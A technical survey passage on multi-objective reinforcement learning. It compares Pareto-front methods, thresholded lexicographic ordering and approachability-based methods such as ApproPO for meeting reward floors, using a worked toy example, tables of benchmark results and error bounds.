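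Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object to the usual alternative of adjusting a single reward by trial and error, because a designer who does this stops at the first acceptable behaviour and never sees what else was possible. For example, one hand-designed reward for engaging a wet clutch quickly and smoothly gave acceptable results, but a later study tried several ways of scoring the two objectives and found better policies.

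### What weighted sums can find

Most Pareto-front methods maximise weighted sums. For every choice of positive weights, a convex coverage set contains at least one policy with the highest weighted return. In the toy case, A and B form such a set. C is not in the set because no weights make C the best, although neither A nor B dominates it.

The simplest way to find the set is to run an ordinary learning algorithm once for each weight vector on a grid. Optimistic linear support, one of the methods in Hayes and colleagues' survey, chooses the weights adaptively. In the toy case, its first two runs would each put all the weight on one objective, finding A and B. Their weighted returns, 10w and 10(1 − w), are equal at w = ½, where an undiscovered policy could improve on them most. A third run at that point finds nothing better than 5, so the set is complete. A grid in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs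 to find the same two policies.

Roijers and colleagues explain that mixing the policies in a convex coverage set gives the whole front, so two policies can be enough to represent a front with infinitely many points. No return vector can lie beyond the mixtures, because it would beat all of them for some weights, and the set already contains a best policy for every choice of weights. In the toy case, one mixture of A and B gives (5, 5), which dominates C, and other mixtures give the rest of the front.

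The agent therefore needs all the undominated deterministic policies only if it may not randomise and the users' preferences don't follow a weighted sum. There can be good reasons to forbid randomising. For example, patients may object to a doctor who chooses between treatments by tossing a coin, and a town below a dam would not accept a policy with a small chance of emptying the reservoir.

An agent that chooses repeatedly can alternate between actions without randomising. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a one-state problem adapted from White (1982), which has almost the same structure as the toy case. With the toy rewards and a discount factor γ, always playing C earns 4/(1 − γ) on each objective. Alternating between A and B, starting with A, earns 10/(1 − γ²) on the first and 10γ/(1 − γ²) on the second. Both exceed C's returns when γ is above 2/3. The deterministic front can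 thus include policies that change over time, which a table with one action per state cannot represent.

### Storing a set of returns for each action

Van Moffaert and Nowé's Pareto Q-learning (2014) searches directly for undominated deterministic policies. For each action in each state, ordinary Q-learning stores one number, the estimated return from taking that action and acting well afterwards, while Pareto Q-learning stores a set of return vectors, one for each undominated way to continue. It updates the set by collecting the vectors stored for the next state, removing the dominated ones, discounting the rest and adding the reward just received to each.

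These sets can grow quickly. Suppose the agent in the toy case makes n choices in a row, without discounting. Playing C twice is always worse than playing A once and B once, so an undominated policy uses C at most once. There are n + 1 undominated totals without C and n with it, so ten choices give 21, while two policies still make up a convex coverage set. Hayes and colleagues note that the method needs a table of states, and that the one attempt to combine it with deep learning was only a first step.

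### One network for many returns

Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, train a single neural network to represent many policies. The network takes the current state, the return vector the user wants, and the number of steps in which to earn it, and outputs an action. The training data come from the agent's own past episodes. If an episode earned (10, 10) from some state onwards in two steps, the action taken in that state becomes the correct output for that state, return and number of steps. Learning is then a classification problem, which avoids the unstable targets of Q-learning.

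The first episodes are random, so their returns are mostly poor. The algorithm then picks an undominated return from its store, raises the target for one objective by a random amount of up to one standard deviation, and runs the network with the new target. The network often generalises well enough to do slightly better, and the algorithm stores the new episode. It favours episodes with undominated returns and removes episodes whose returns are crowded together in one region, so that the network doesn't forget the rest of the front.

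During an episode, the agent subtracts each reward from the target. If the user asks for (10, 10) in two steps, the agent can play A, which leaves (0, 10) to earn in one step, and then play B. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) uses the same procedure. The remaining target works much like the safety budget in Sauté RL.

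Reymond and colleagues compared their method with two others that make no assumption of weighted sums. One uses evolution strategies to learn a distribution over policies, and the other, the radial algorithm, trains a fixed number of separate policies. The tasks were a submarine search for treasure, a mining cart and a road junction. These are the averages over five runs:

| Task | Measure | Conditioned network | Evolution strategies | Radial algorithm |
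|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | Hypervolume (higher is better) | 22,845 | 17,385 | 22,437 |
| | ε (lower is better) | 0.039 | 0.687 | 0.667 |
| Mining cart | Hypervolume | 198 | 124 | 124 |
| | ε | 0.271 | 1.596 | 1.000 |
| Junction | Hypervolume | 540 | 429 | 466 |
| | ε | 0.247 | 0.660 | 0.408 |

Hypervolume, the most widely used score, is the volume of the region that the learned return vectors dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. It can mislead a designer who wants to meet floors. The treasure task has ten undominated points on a front that curves inwards, and the radial algorithm found only the two at the ends, but its hypervolume was still 98 per cent of the conditioned network's. In the toy case, A and B have a hypervolume of 300 measured from (−10, −10), and C adds only 16, even though C alone meets floors of (4, 4).

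The ε score is more useful here. It is the smallest ε such that every point on the true front has a learned point within ε of it on every objective. So if any policy can meet a given set of floors, the learned set contains one that misses no floor by more than ε. But calculating ε requires the true front, which is usually known only in test problems.

The conditioned network has a weakness in random environments. If an action gives (10, 10) one time in ten and (0, 0) otherwise, a lucky episode enters the store as an undominated return. The network then learns to choose this action whenever the user asks for (10, 10), although its expected return is only (1, 1). A designer who sets floors on expected returns should therefore test a policy over many episodes before relying on it to achieve the requested return.

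### Recent front methods

Many newer methods condition the network on the objectives' weights. *MO-Playground* (2026) trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's parameters, to produce a policy for any given weight vector. It runs many simulations in parallel on graphics processors to speed up training. Since it maximises weighted sums, it finds only convex fronts, but that is enough for an agent that may mix policies. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with ten earlier multi-objective algorithms, including Pareto conditioned networks, on tasks that include simulated robots with up to five objectives.

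Rankings can still depend on the measure used. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists nine hypervolumes for a simulated swimming robot, ranging from 1.67 to 3.20 million. The entry with the highest hypervolume has a sparsity, a measure of the gaps between neighbouring points, of about 89,000, while the entry with the lowest sparsity, about 10,000, has a hypervolume of 2.79 million. On a hopping robot with three objectives, one entry leads on both measures, with a hypervolume of 36 billion. Gaps matter a great deal unless the agent can mix neighbouring policies.

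### The part of the front that floors keep

Once the agent in the toy case can mix policies, floors of (4, 4) leave only the segment of the front from (4, 6) to (6, 4). Its ends are the two constrained optima, one for each choice of which return to maximise. The segment is a fifth of the front's length, so a designer who has settled on these floors has no use for the other four-fifths.

The waste grows with the number of objectives. Suppose there are K objectives and K actions, each of which earns 10 on its own objective and nothing on the others. The front then consists of all non-negative return vectors that add up to 10. If the floors add up to 8, the acceptable part is a copy of the front shrunk to a fifth of its size in each of its K − 1 dimensions, so its share is (1/5)ᴷ⁻¹. The cost of a grid grows at the same time:

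| Objectives | Acceptable share of the front | Weight vectors on a grid in steps of 0.1 | Steering rounds that guarantee an expected distance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 11 | 200 |
| 3 | 4% | 66 | 300 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 1,001 | 500 |
| 9 | 0.0003% | 43,758 | 900 |

The last column comes from Blackwell's bound D/√t, with D² at most 100K because all returns and floors lie between 0 and 10. Each grid point and each steering round requires finding the best policy for one weight vector, so the two columns count roughly the same kind of work. The two methods don't guarantee the same accuracy at these counts, and both counts are pessimistic because steering can reuse policies it already has and an adaptive search can skip most of the grid. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of objectives, while the steering bound grows in proportion to it.

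Reymond and colleagues encountered this growth when they tested two to nine objectives. The radial algorithm needed so many separate policies that they couldn't run it with more than five objectives. They could run the conditioned network with all nine, although the evolution strategies matched or beat it on ε with up to four.

Target-set methods avoid exponential growth in computation only if the agent learns just for the directions that arise. Mannor and Shimkin's many-directions algorithm also learns for other directions, so it does not avoid this growth.

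### Moving the floors

A designer who has the Pareto front can change the floors without more training. The designer solves the same linear programme for the largest worst margin, with the learned policies' shares of the mixture as the unknowns. If the floors in the toy case change from (4, 4) to (3, 6), the agent can meet them by playing A between 30 and 40 per cent of the time and B otherwise. A target-set learner would have to resume its search, though it could start from the policies it has stored.

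Front methods are therefore the better choice when there are two or three objectives and the floors are unknown, under negotiation or likely to change often. They also suit a designer who wants to see how much a floor would reduce the achievable returns on other objectives before committing to it. A target-set method is better when the floors are fixed, there are many objectives or experience is hard to collect. It also suits problems with an opponent, because a policy's return vector then depends on how the opponent plays and is not a single point on a front.

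Some methods fall between these two approaches. Q-steering, Vamplew and colleagues' algorithm with a movable target, doesn't need the floors or the front to be complete beforehand. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) helps the user choose a policy after learning, when the set may be too large to read through. Its method searches for the user's favourite among mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set, and builds a statistical model of the user's preferences from comparisons between options.

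### Utility of the average, or average utility

A utility function u turns a return vector into a single score for how much the user likes it. Work on fronts distinguishes two ways to apply it. If R is the vector of total rewards in one episode, the user can care about either

- u(E[R]), the utility of the expected return, known as scalarised expected returns (SER); or
- E[u(R)], the expected utility of the return, known as expected scalarised returns (ESR).

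Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days can make up for late ones, so SER is appropriate. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey counts separately, so the commuter needs ESR. A floor on the expected return is an SER criterion, and a floor on each episode's return is an ESR criterion.

The two criteria agree when u is a weighted sum, but otherwise they can rank policies differently. In the toy case, let u be the smaller of the two returns. Under SER, tossing a fair coin between A and B scores 5 and C scores 4. Under ESR, C still scores 4, but the coin toss scores 0 because every episode has one return of zero.

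The choice also affects which policies a front method has to keep. Under ESR, a mixed policy's score is the average of its components' scores, so it can never beat the best of them. Mixtures of A and B therefore don't make C unnecessary, and an agent that has learned only the convex coverage set lacks the best policy. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) defines a coverage set for each criterion, but in 2021 Hayes and colleagues still described the ESR coverage set as an open problem.

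As with per-episode floors, the best action under ESR depends on what the agent has already earned, but ordinary Q-learning accounts only for future rewards. The expected utility policy gradient, a method designed for ESR, adds past and future rewards before applying u.

### Clipping at the floor and comparing in order

A designer may know which objectives matter most but not want to examine a Pareto front. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed thresholded lexicographic ordering for this case in 1998. The designer ranks the objectives by importance and sets a floor τᵢ for each one except the last. To compare two return vectors, one replaces each value zᵢ except the last with min(zᵢ, τᵢ), then checks the objectives in ranked order. The vector with the higher value at the first difference is preferred.

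In the toy case, let the first objective have priority and a floor of 4. After clipping, A is (4, 0), B is (0, 10) and C is (4, 4). Among these deterministic policies, the ordering ranks C first, because A and C tie on the first objective and beat B, and C beats A on the second. The constrained optimum is (4, 6), which the agent reaches by playing A 40 per cent of the time and B otherwise. The ordering misses this optimum only because it is restricted to deterministic policies. If it were applied to mixtures, it would rank (4, 6) first. Mannor and Shimkin make this point about the 1998 algorithm, which searches for the best deterministic policy although constrained problems generally require randomising.

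Ordering the floors by priority helps when they conflict, because it determines which one to meet first. With floors of (6, 6) and mixing allowed, steering leads to (5, 5), which misses both floors by 1. If both values are clipped at 6 and the first has priority, the ordering leads to (6, 4), which meets the first floor and misses the second by 2. The second result is preferable if the first floor is a safety limit and the second a convenience.

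Varying the floor can also find a Pareto front. Among deterministic policies, a floor of 0 on the first objective selects B, any floor above 0 and up to 4 selects C, and any floor above 4 and up to 10 selects A. No weighted sum can select C. Roijers and colleagues report that Vamplew and others varied the floor in this way in 2011.

### Where thresholded Q-learning fails

Turning the ordering into a learning algorithm has proved difficult. Li and Czarnecki's *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out the usual approach. The agent learns a value Qᵢ for each objective and clips it to min(τᵢ, Qᵢ). In each state, it keeps the actions with the highest clipped value for the first objective, then the best of these for the second, and so on. But applying the ordering in each state is not the same as applying it to whole policies, so the agent can learn a policy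 that is not the best under the ordering.

Thresholded Q-learning can fail when rewards arrive before the end of an episode. Suppose the agent has already received (10, 0) by chance, the floor on the first total is 8, and it must now play A, B or C. It has met the floor and should play B, for a total of (10, 10). But its values cover only future rewards, so it applies the floor of 8 to those alone, plays A and ends with (20, 0). Vamplew and others found in 2011 that thresholded Q-learning did much better than weighted sums when most of the good policies lay on an inward-curving part of the front, but worse when rewards arrived along the way. Issabekov and Vamplew confirmed in 2012 that it can fail to settle on a suitable policy in such tasks.

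*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports another failure, which occurs in a maze where the agent receives the constrained reward only at the end. The agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid penalty tiles. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, the floor is 1 and γ is 0.9. The step into the goal has a value of 1, but the step before it has a value of only 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. Almost everywhere in the maze, the agent's estimated value is below the floor, so it ignores the penalties and takes the shortest path.

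Removing the discount causes the opposite problem. Every action has a value of 1 as long as the agent can still reach the goal later, so the agent can avoid the penalty tiles forever without reaching the goal. This problem didn't appear in earlier experiments with the treasure task because the second objective there was to finish quickly.

### Attempts at a repair

Roijers and colleagues describe two ways Geibel proposed in 2006 to handle rewards that arrive early. One adds the rewards earned so far to the estimated future return before clipping, but it may not converge. The other makes those rewards part of the state and converges to the correct policy, but slowly, because there are many more states to learn.

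Other researchers replaced the floors with slacks. Instead of requiring arrival within 30 minutes, for example, a slack might allow a journey up to 20 per cent slower than the fastest possible. Wray and colleagues proved in 2015 that one such method converges if the slacks are small enough, but Tercan and Prabhu consider such slacks generally too small to express what users want. Slacks of a uniform size also fail in their maze. Skalse and colleagues' 2022 methods avoid the difficulty by using a strict order, with tiny slacks or none. In the toy case, a strict order chooses A, which returns (10, 0), because any gain on the first objective outweighs everything on the second. It therefore doesn't suit a designer who needs only 4 on the first objective.

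Tercan and Prabhu's own fix adjusts the policy directly, without learning clipped values. At each update, the algorithm selects the most important objective still below its floor, or the last objective if all the floors are met. It then calculates that objective's gradient, the direction of change that would improve it fastest. If moving in that direction would harm a more important objective, the algorithm turns the direction until it is at an angle of at most 90° − Δ to the more important objective's gradient.

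With Δ = 0, the turned direction leaves the more important objective unchanged only for infinitely small steps, so a step of ordinary size can still reduce it. A larger Δ adds a safety margin. Tercan and Prabhu prove that the method never worsens a more important objective if the steps are small enough and the returns are smooth, concave functions of the policy's parameters. The returns of neural-network policies are usually not concave, so the proof doesn't cover the experiments.

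The results are encouraging but not reliable. In a maze where the agent's first priority was to avoid penalties along the way, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes. When the first priority was to reach the goal, only 4 of 10 did. In another test, the agent had to find one fruit among 32, each with a different mix of six nutrients. The method succeeded with a suitable Δ, while Δ = 0 and thresholded Q-learning both failed. However, each setting was run only three times.

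Tercan and Prabhu also outline a solution that uses constrained methods. The agent checks whether it can meet the most important floor, then the first two together, and so on until a set of floors is infeasible. It then keeps the floors it can meet and maximises the reward whose floor failed. With floors of (6, 6) in the toy case, it can meet the first floor alone but not both, so it maximises the second return while still meeting the first floor and again ends at (6, 4). Binary search also works, because adding a floor never makes an infeasible set feasible. With 20 ranked floors, it needs at most five feasibility tests instead of 20.

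## Learning to reach a convex target set with ordinary reinforcement learning

Steering deals with one weighted sum of the rewards at a time, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can supply the policies. Miryoosefi and colleagues use this fact in approachability-based policy optimisation (ApproPO), which works in rounds. In each round, ApproPO chooses a weight for each reward, uses the ordinary algorithm to train a policy on the weighted sum, measures that policy's return vector and adjusts the weights. At the end, it returns a mixed policy that picks one of the trained policies uniformly at random.

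### The distance to the target set as a game

The derivation starts with a target set that is a convex cone, meaning that sums and non-negative multiples of its points stay inside it. The orthant with its corner at zero is a cone, but the one with its corner at (4, 4) is not, because halving (4, 4) gives (2, 2), which is outside it.

Shifting the rewards solves this. Subtract (1 − γ)τᵢ from reward i at every step. The discounted total of these subtractions is

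(1 − γ)τᵢ · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = τᵢ,

so the return becomes zᵢ − τᵢ and its floor becomes zero. If an episode can end early, the subtractions have to continue after the end, or the designer can subtract all of τᵢ at the first step. In the toy case, with floors of (4, 4), A's shifted return is (6, −4).

The polar cone of a cone C contains every vector λ for which λ · x ≤ 0 for all x in C. Miryoosefi and colleagues use a lemma that the distance from x to C is the largest value of λ · x over all λ in the polar cone of length at most 1. For floors, the polar cone contains the vectors with no positive entries. Writing w = −λ turns them into non-negative weights, and the distance becomes

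d(z, W) = max { w · (τ − z) : w ≥ 0, ‖w‖ ≤ 1 }.

This follows from the shortfalls s. Since w has no negative entries, w · (τ − z) is at most w · s, which is at most ‖s‖. The weights s/‖s‖ reach ‖s‖. For A under floors of (4, 4), the best weights are (0, 1) and the distance is 4.

Finding the closest mixed policy is therefore a game between two players. One picks the weights w to maximise w · (τ − z), and the other picks the policy to minimise it. The policy player wants the mixture with the smallest worst-case value of w · (τ − z), which is the mixture's distance to the target set. By the minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same if the weights are chosen first. The policy player then only has to maximise w · z, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward w · r.

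Other convex target sets need a further step. For a bounded set such as a ball, Miryoosefi and colleagues add a constant coordinate to every return vector and replace the set with a cone in the larger space. Shimkin avoids this step by using a more general formula, in which the distance from a point z to the set is the maximum, over all vectors u of length at most 1, of u · z minus the largest value of u · y for any point y in the set.

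### How the weights follow the shortfalls

ApproPO updates the weights by online gradient descent. After a round with return vector zₜ, it

1. adds η(τ − zₜ) to the weights, where η is a small step size;
2. replaces any negative weight with zero;
3. scales the weights back to length 1 if they have become longer.

If the weights start at zero and the last two steps never change them, the weights after T rounds are ηT(τ − z̄), where z̄ is the average return vector so far. They are therefore proportional to the current shortfalls, as in the Lagrangian method. The second step discards credit for past surpluses, and the third gradually reduces the influence of early rounds.

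Shimkin shows the exact connection to Blackwell's rule. If the weight player always picks the weights that would have earned the most over all earlier rounds, those weights maximise w · (τ − z̄). They are therefore the shortfalls of the average, scaled to unit length, which is Blackwell's steering direction.

The toy case with infeasible floors of (6, 6) shows why the limit on length matters. Here η is 0.1, and the agent breaks the initial tie by playing A:

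| Round | Weights | Action | New weights | Average return so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | A | (0, 0.6) | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0.6) | B | (0.6, 0.2) | (5, 5) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.2) | A | (0.2, 0.8) | (6.67, 3.33) |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.8) | B | (0.8, 0.4) | (5, 5) |
| 5 | (0.8, 0.4) | A | (0.37, 0.93) | (6, 4) |
| 6 | (0.37, 0.93) | B | (0.88, 0.48) | (5, 5) |

In round 5 the weight vector reaches (0.4, 1.0), which exceeds the maximum length, so the algorithm scales it down. The weights eventually alternate between about (0.90, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.90), while the average return settles at (5, 5). The Lagrange multipliers for the same floors would grow without limit.

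### A guarantee that takes a million rounds

Let v be the smallest distance from the target set that any mixed policy can reach. The closest mixture has a penalty of at most v under any weights, so a best reply to the current weights also has a penalty of at most v in each round. The distance from the final average z̄ to the target set equals the average penalty under the fixed weights that maximize it in hindsight. This distance therefore exceeds v by at most the weight player's average regret, which is the average penalty under those fixed weights minus the average penalty under the weights the player used.

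Bounding the regret takes one more calculation. Let w* be the best fixed weights and G the greatest possible length of τ − zₜ. Clipping and scaling never move the weights further from w*, so each update changes their squared distance from w* by at most

−2η(w* − wₜ) · (τ − zₜ) + η²G².

Adding this up over T rounds, starting from zero weights, shows that the total regret is at most 1/(2η) + ηG²T/2. With η = 1/(G√T), this equals G√T, and so

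d(z̄, W) ≤ v + G/√T.

Miryoosefi and colleagues' version allows for errors. If R is the greatest length of a shifted reward vector at any step, their bound is

v + (R/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

Here ε₀ is how far a trained policy's weighted return may fall below the best possible, and ε₁ is the error in measuring a return vector. The proof uses 1 as the greatest distance between two permitted weight vectors. For floors, this distance can be √2, as between (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the bound still holds if the weights start at zero.

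With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and no errors, the guaranteed excess distance is 100/√T. It falls to 1 after 10,000 rounds and to 0.1 after a million, and each round may involve training a policy from scratch. Because R limits the length of the whole vector, the number of rounds needed doubles if two rewards can each reach 1 at the same step. Returns can be as large as 100 here, so a distance of 0.1 is very precise. For most purposes, the errors ε₀ and ε₁ are a bigger concern because more rounds do not reduce them.

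### Reusing policies and accepting good enough replies

Two changes make the method practical. The first applies when the designer wants to meet the floors but doesn't need the closest point if they can't be met. The trained policy then only has to satisfy w · z ≥ w · τ, rather than be the best for the current weights. If no policy can satisfy this condition, the floors are infeasible. In the toy case, C is never a best reply, but with floors of (4, 4) it satisfies the condition for all weights, so the agent could play C in every round and meet both floors exactly.

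In practice, the learning algorithm runs until its average weighted reward over the last n episodes rises above a threshold slightly below zero, after the shift. The same episodes provide the estimate of the return vector, so no extra experience is needed. Miryoosefi and colleagues point out that the policy may still be changing during those episodes. If it is, the algorithm can return a mixture of the last n versions of the policy instead of the final one.

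The second change is a cache of all trained policies and their estimated return vectors. When the weights change, ApproPO first checks whether a stored policy is good enough, which takes one weighted sum per policy. If none is, it continues training from the best one. In the toy case with floors of (4, 4), at least one of A and B is good enough for every choice of weights, so the agent needs no further training once both are cached.

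Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Policy Efficient Reduction Approach to Convex Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that methods of this type have to cache a large set of policies, which may take too much memory for big networks. However, the final mixture needs only K policies for K floors. The designer can find them with the worst-margin linear programme and delete the rest. This depends on accurate return estimates, because with only a few policies, the errors no longer average out.

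*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) solves a similar game using only data collected beforehand, and stops when the gap between the two players is small enough. The same test works for floors. The average policy gives an upper limit on the smallest achievable distance to the target set, and the best reply to the average weights gives a lower limit. With floors of (6, 6), an average return of (5, 5) gives an upper limit of 1.41. If the average weights are (0.7, 0.7) and the best reply to them has a weighted return of 7, the lower limit is 0.7 × 12 − 7 = 1.4. Training can stop there because no policy can come much closer.

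### The Mars rover test

Miryoosefi and colleagues compared ApproPO with RCPO, the Lagrangian method, on a small grid world called Mars rover. The agent has to cross the grid from the top left to the bottom right without hitting a rock. At each step, it loses a small amount of reward and has a 5 per cent chance of taking a random action instead of the one it chose. An episode ends at the goal, at a rock or after 300 steps.

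Both methods used the same actor-critic algorithm with the same settings, but the learning rate for the weights or multipliers was tuned separately for each. RCPO maximised the reward while keeping the discounted probability of hitting a rock at or below 0.2. ApproPO had to meet the same limit and a reward floor of −0.17. Averaged over 25 runs, ApproPO met the safety limit and reached a reward similar to RCPO's after about 8,000 environment steps, roughly as many as RCPO needed.

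The comparison favours ApproPO in one respect. The researchers set its floor just below the reward that RCPO finally reached, so ApproPO started with information about how much reward was possible, while RCPO had to find this out. The comparison is fair for a designer who has a fixed floor. A designer who doesn't know how much reward is possible would need to search for the right floor, and the experiment doesn't measure how many steps that would take.

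A second version of the task also required the agent to spread its visits over the upper-right half of the grid. The distance between its visit frequencies and an even spread had to be at most 0.12, a limit chosen so that ApproPO would not meet it by accident. ApproPO then needed 66 weights instead of 2, still far fewer than the 8,704 parameters of its policy network. It visited the cells more evenly and still met the safety limit, with a similar reward. RCPO can't impose this requirement directly because it handles only separate limits on each quantity.

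The test suggests that the error bound is far too pessimistic for small problems. Even if every step were a separate round, 8,000 steps would be less than 1 per cent of a million rounds. But one grid world is not much evidence about larger tasks, where training a good reply can be hard.

### Can the distance shrink faster?

Minimising the squared distance instead may give a faster rate. The Frank–Wolfe method minimises a smooth function over a convex region by repeatedly finding the point that minimises a linear approximation and moving part of the way towards that point. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses this method inside a constrained learner and notes that its error falls as 1/T for smooth functions.

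Half the squared distance to an orthant is smooth, and the shortfalls determine how quickly it changes as z moves in a given direction. The return vector of a best reply to the shortfalls therefore minimizes the linear approximation. Moving z a share 1/(t + 1) of the way to that vector in round t + 1 gives Blackwell's rule without an opponent. With slightly larger moves, d² approaches its minimum v² at a rate of 1/T.

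If the floors are feasible, v is zero and d still falls only as 1/√T. If they are infeasible, then

d² − v² = (d − v)(d + v) ≥ 2v(d − v),

so the excess distance d − v falls as 1/T. Rather oddly, the guarantee improves when the floors can't be met.

An agent can also recompute the shares of all its stored policies after each round instead of keeping them equal. In the toy case, it finds the exact answer as soon as it has A and B. If there are finitely many deterministic policies and the replies are exact, this procedure always finishes, because each new policy either brings the best mixture closer to the target set or is proof that no policy can. It could still take many rounds.

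*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) extends the game to any goal that is a convex function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. For example, the agent can learn to imitate an expert by minimising the squared distance between its own frequencies and the expert's. Its policy player also uses ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Exploring an unknown game

ApproPO's bound is stated in rounds and doesn't cover the experience needed to train a policy in each one. An agent that never visits part of its environment can't know how good its replies are. Yu and colleagues address both exploration and an opponent in Markov games with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities.

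Before each episode, their algorithm plans for the current weights by working backwards from the last step. It estimates the weighted return for every state and pair of actions, and adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has observed that combination. It then solves a small game in each state and plays the agent's strategy from the solution. The bonus encourages the agent to try rarely used actions, which either turn out to be as good as estimated or provide data that improves the estimates and shrinks the bonus. After the episode, the algorithm updates its transition estimates and its weights, using either Blackwell's direction or a gradient step for the weights.

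Suppose there are K rewards, S states, H steps per episode, A actions for the agent and A′ for the opponent, with each reward between 0 and 1 at every step. After N episodes, with high probability, the distance from the average return to the target set is at most of the order of

δ + √(min(K, S) · K · H⁴SAA′/N),

ignoring logarithms. The algorithm doesn't need to know δ, the margin by which an unreachable target set would have to expand. If K is at most S, the second term doubles when the number of floors doubles and halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The bound covers the returns that the agent collects while it is learning, which ApproPO's bound does not.

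A weak opponent might allow the agent to get closer than δ, but the agent isn't guaranteed to do so. Yu and colleagues considered comparing the agent with the best reply to whatever the opponent did, but rejected the idea because it is computationally intractable in Markov games, even with only one reward.

Without an opponent, the H⁴ in the second term of the bound becomes H³, which makes that term ten times smaller for episodes of 100 steps. The improvement comes from bonuses based on the estimated variance of future returns. In a game, the agent can't estimate this variance because it doesn't know the opponent's policy.

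Known lower bounds show that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve the dependence on S, A, H and N by more than logarithmic factors. The dependence on the number of rewards, K, might still be improved, because the upper bound grows in proportion to K and the best known lower bound in proportion to √K. An algorithm could also be much faster on typical environments, since the lower bounds apply to the hardest ones.

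### Exploring first and choosing the weights afterwards

*A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) separates exploration from the floors. The agent first explores without using any rewards, planning routes to the states and actions where its model is least certain. It continues until the model is accurate enough to find a nearly optimal policy for any weights.

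The second stage is the familiar game. In each round, the agent computes a policy for the current weights from its model, runs it for one episode and takes a gradient step. To come within ε of the smallest possible distance, this stage needs about H²/ε² episodes. That is tiny compared with the exploration stage, as a process with 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps per episode and 3 rewards shows. The table gives the number of episodes each method needs, leaving out constants and logarithms, and includes an earlier constrained method by Brantley and colleagues:

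| Method | Episodes needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Brantley and colleagues | K²H³S²A/ε² | 3.6 billion/ε² |
| Yu and colleagues | min(K, S) · H³SA/ε² | 12 million/ε² |
| Miryoosefi and Jin, exploration | min(K, S) · H⁴SA/ε² | 240 million/ε² |
| Miryoosefi and Jin, second stage | H²/ε² | 400/ε² |

These figures show how the experience needed grows, but they leave out constants, so they aren't realistic estimates of the total. Exploring without rewards adds a factor of H, because the variance-based bonuses don't work when the rewards are unknown.

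In return, the designer can change the floors without further exploration. The floors affect only the second stage, so new ones require another 400/ε² episodes in the example. A target-set method with a reusable model therefore has some of the flexibility of a Pareto front without computing one. However, the agent ignores the floors throughout exploration, so this approach is unsuitable where violations during training do real harm.

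Miryoosefi and Jin also cover environments with infinitely many states, provided that transitions and rewards are linear in a known list of features. At the time, no other method had a guarantee for this setting. With d features and H steps per episode, the agent needs about d³H⁶/ε² episodes. For only 10 features and 20 steps, that is 64 billion/ε² episodes, so the result is more a proof of what is possible in principle than a guide to what a robot could learn.

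The same two stages work against an opponent once the agent has explored by playing both sides. Its average return then approaches the target set at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of states, but a small error from the exploration stage never disappears.

### Choosing a compromise when the floors are infeasible

If no policy can meet the floors, the version of ApproPO that accepts good-enough replies can report this and stop. The version that uses best replies finds the closest achievable point, which depends on the units of the rewards, as the toy case with floors of (6, 6) showed.

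Suppose one original unit of shortfall on the second objective counts as a units, while the first objective keeps its scale. The two shortfalls add up to 2 at any sensible compromise, so the agent minimises

s₁² + a²s₂² subject to s₁ + s₂ = 2.

The solution is s₁ = 2a²/(1 + a²) and s₂ = 2/(1 + a²). When a = 2, s₁ = 1.6 and s₂ = 0.4, which gives (4.4, 5.6). This lies between the earlier results of (5, 5) for equal units and about (4.02, 5.98) for a = 10.

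More generally, where the rewards trade off one for one, each shortfall is inversely proportional to the square of its reward's scale. A designer who would accept three times as much shortfall on the first objective as on the second should therefore multiply the second reward by √3, not by 3. A natural starting point is to divide each reward by its largest tolerable shortfall, so that a scaled shortfall of 1 is just tolerable for every objective.

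The measure of distance matters too. Yu and colleagues suggest that other distances may be useful in practice, and only the limit on the weights has to change. If each weight can be anything from 0 to 1, the largest value of w · (τ − z) is the sum of the shortfalls. If the weights can add up to at most 1, it is the largest single shortfall. For floors of (6, 6), these measures lead to different compromises:

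| Quantity to minimise | Equal units | Second objective in units ten times finer |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | (5, 5) | (4.02, 5.98) |
| Largest shortfall | (5, 5) | (4.18, 5.82) |
| Sum of shortfalls | Any point from (4, 6) to (6, 4) | (4, 6) |

All three depend on the units. The sum is the most extreme, because it assigns the whole shortfall to whichever objective has the coarser units.

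### Aspiration sets: meeting a target without maximising

Every policy that ApproPO trains with best replies maximises some weighted sum of the rewards, even if the final mixture only has to be good enough. By contrast, Dima and colleagues designed their agent to avoid maximising. They don't assume that more of a measured quantity is always better, so they bound the aspiration set, the region that the agent's expected totals must reach.

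Suppose a faulty sensor in the toy case adds an action D with a recorded return of (1000, 4). With floors of (4, 4), the agent can play D every time. If both expected returns must lie between 4 and 6, the agent can play D in at most about one episode in 300. The ceiling of 6 limits only the expected return, so ruling D out completely would take a separate rule.

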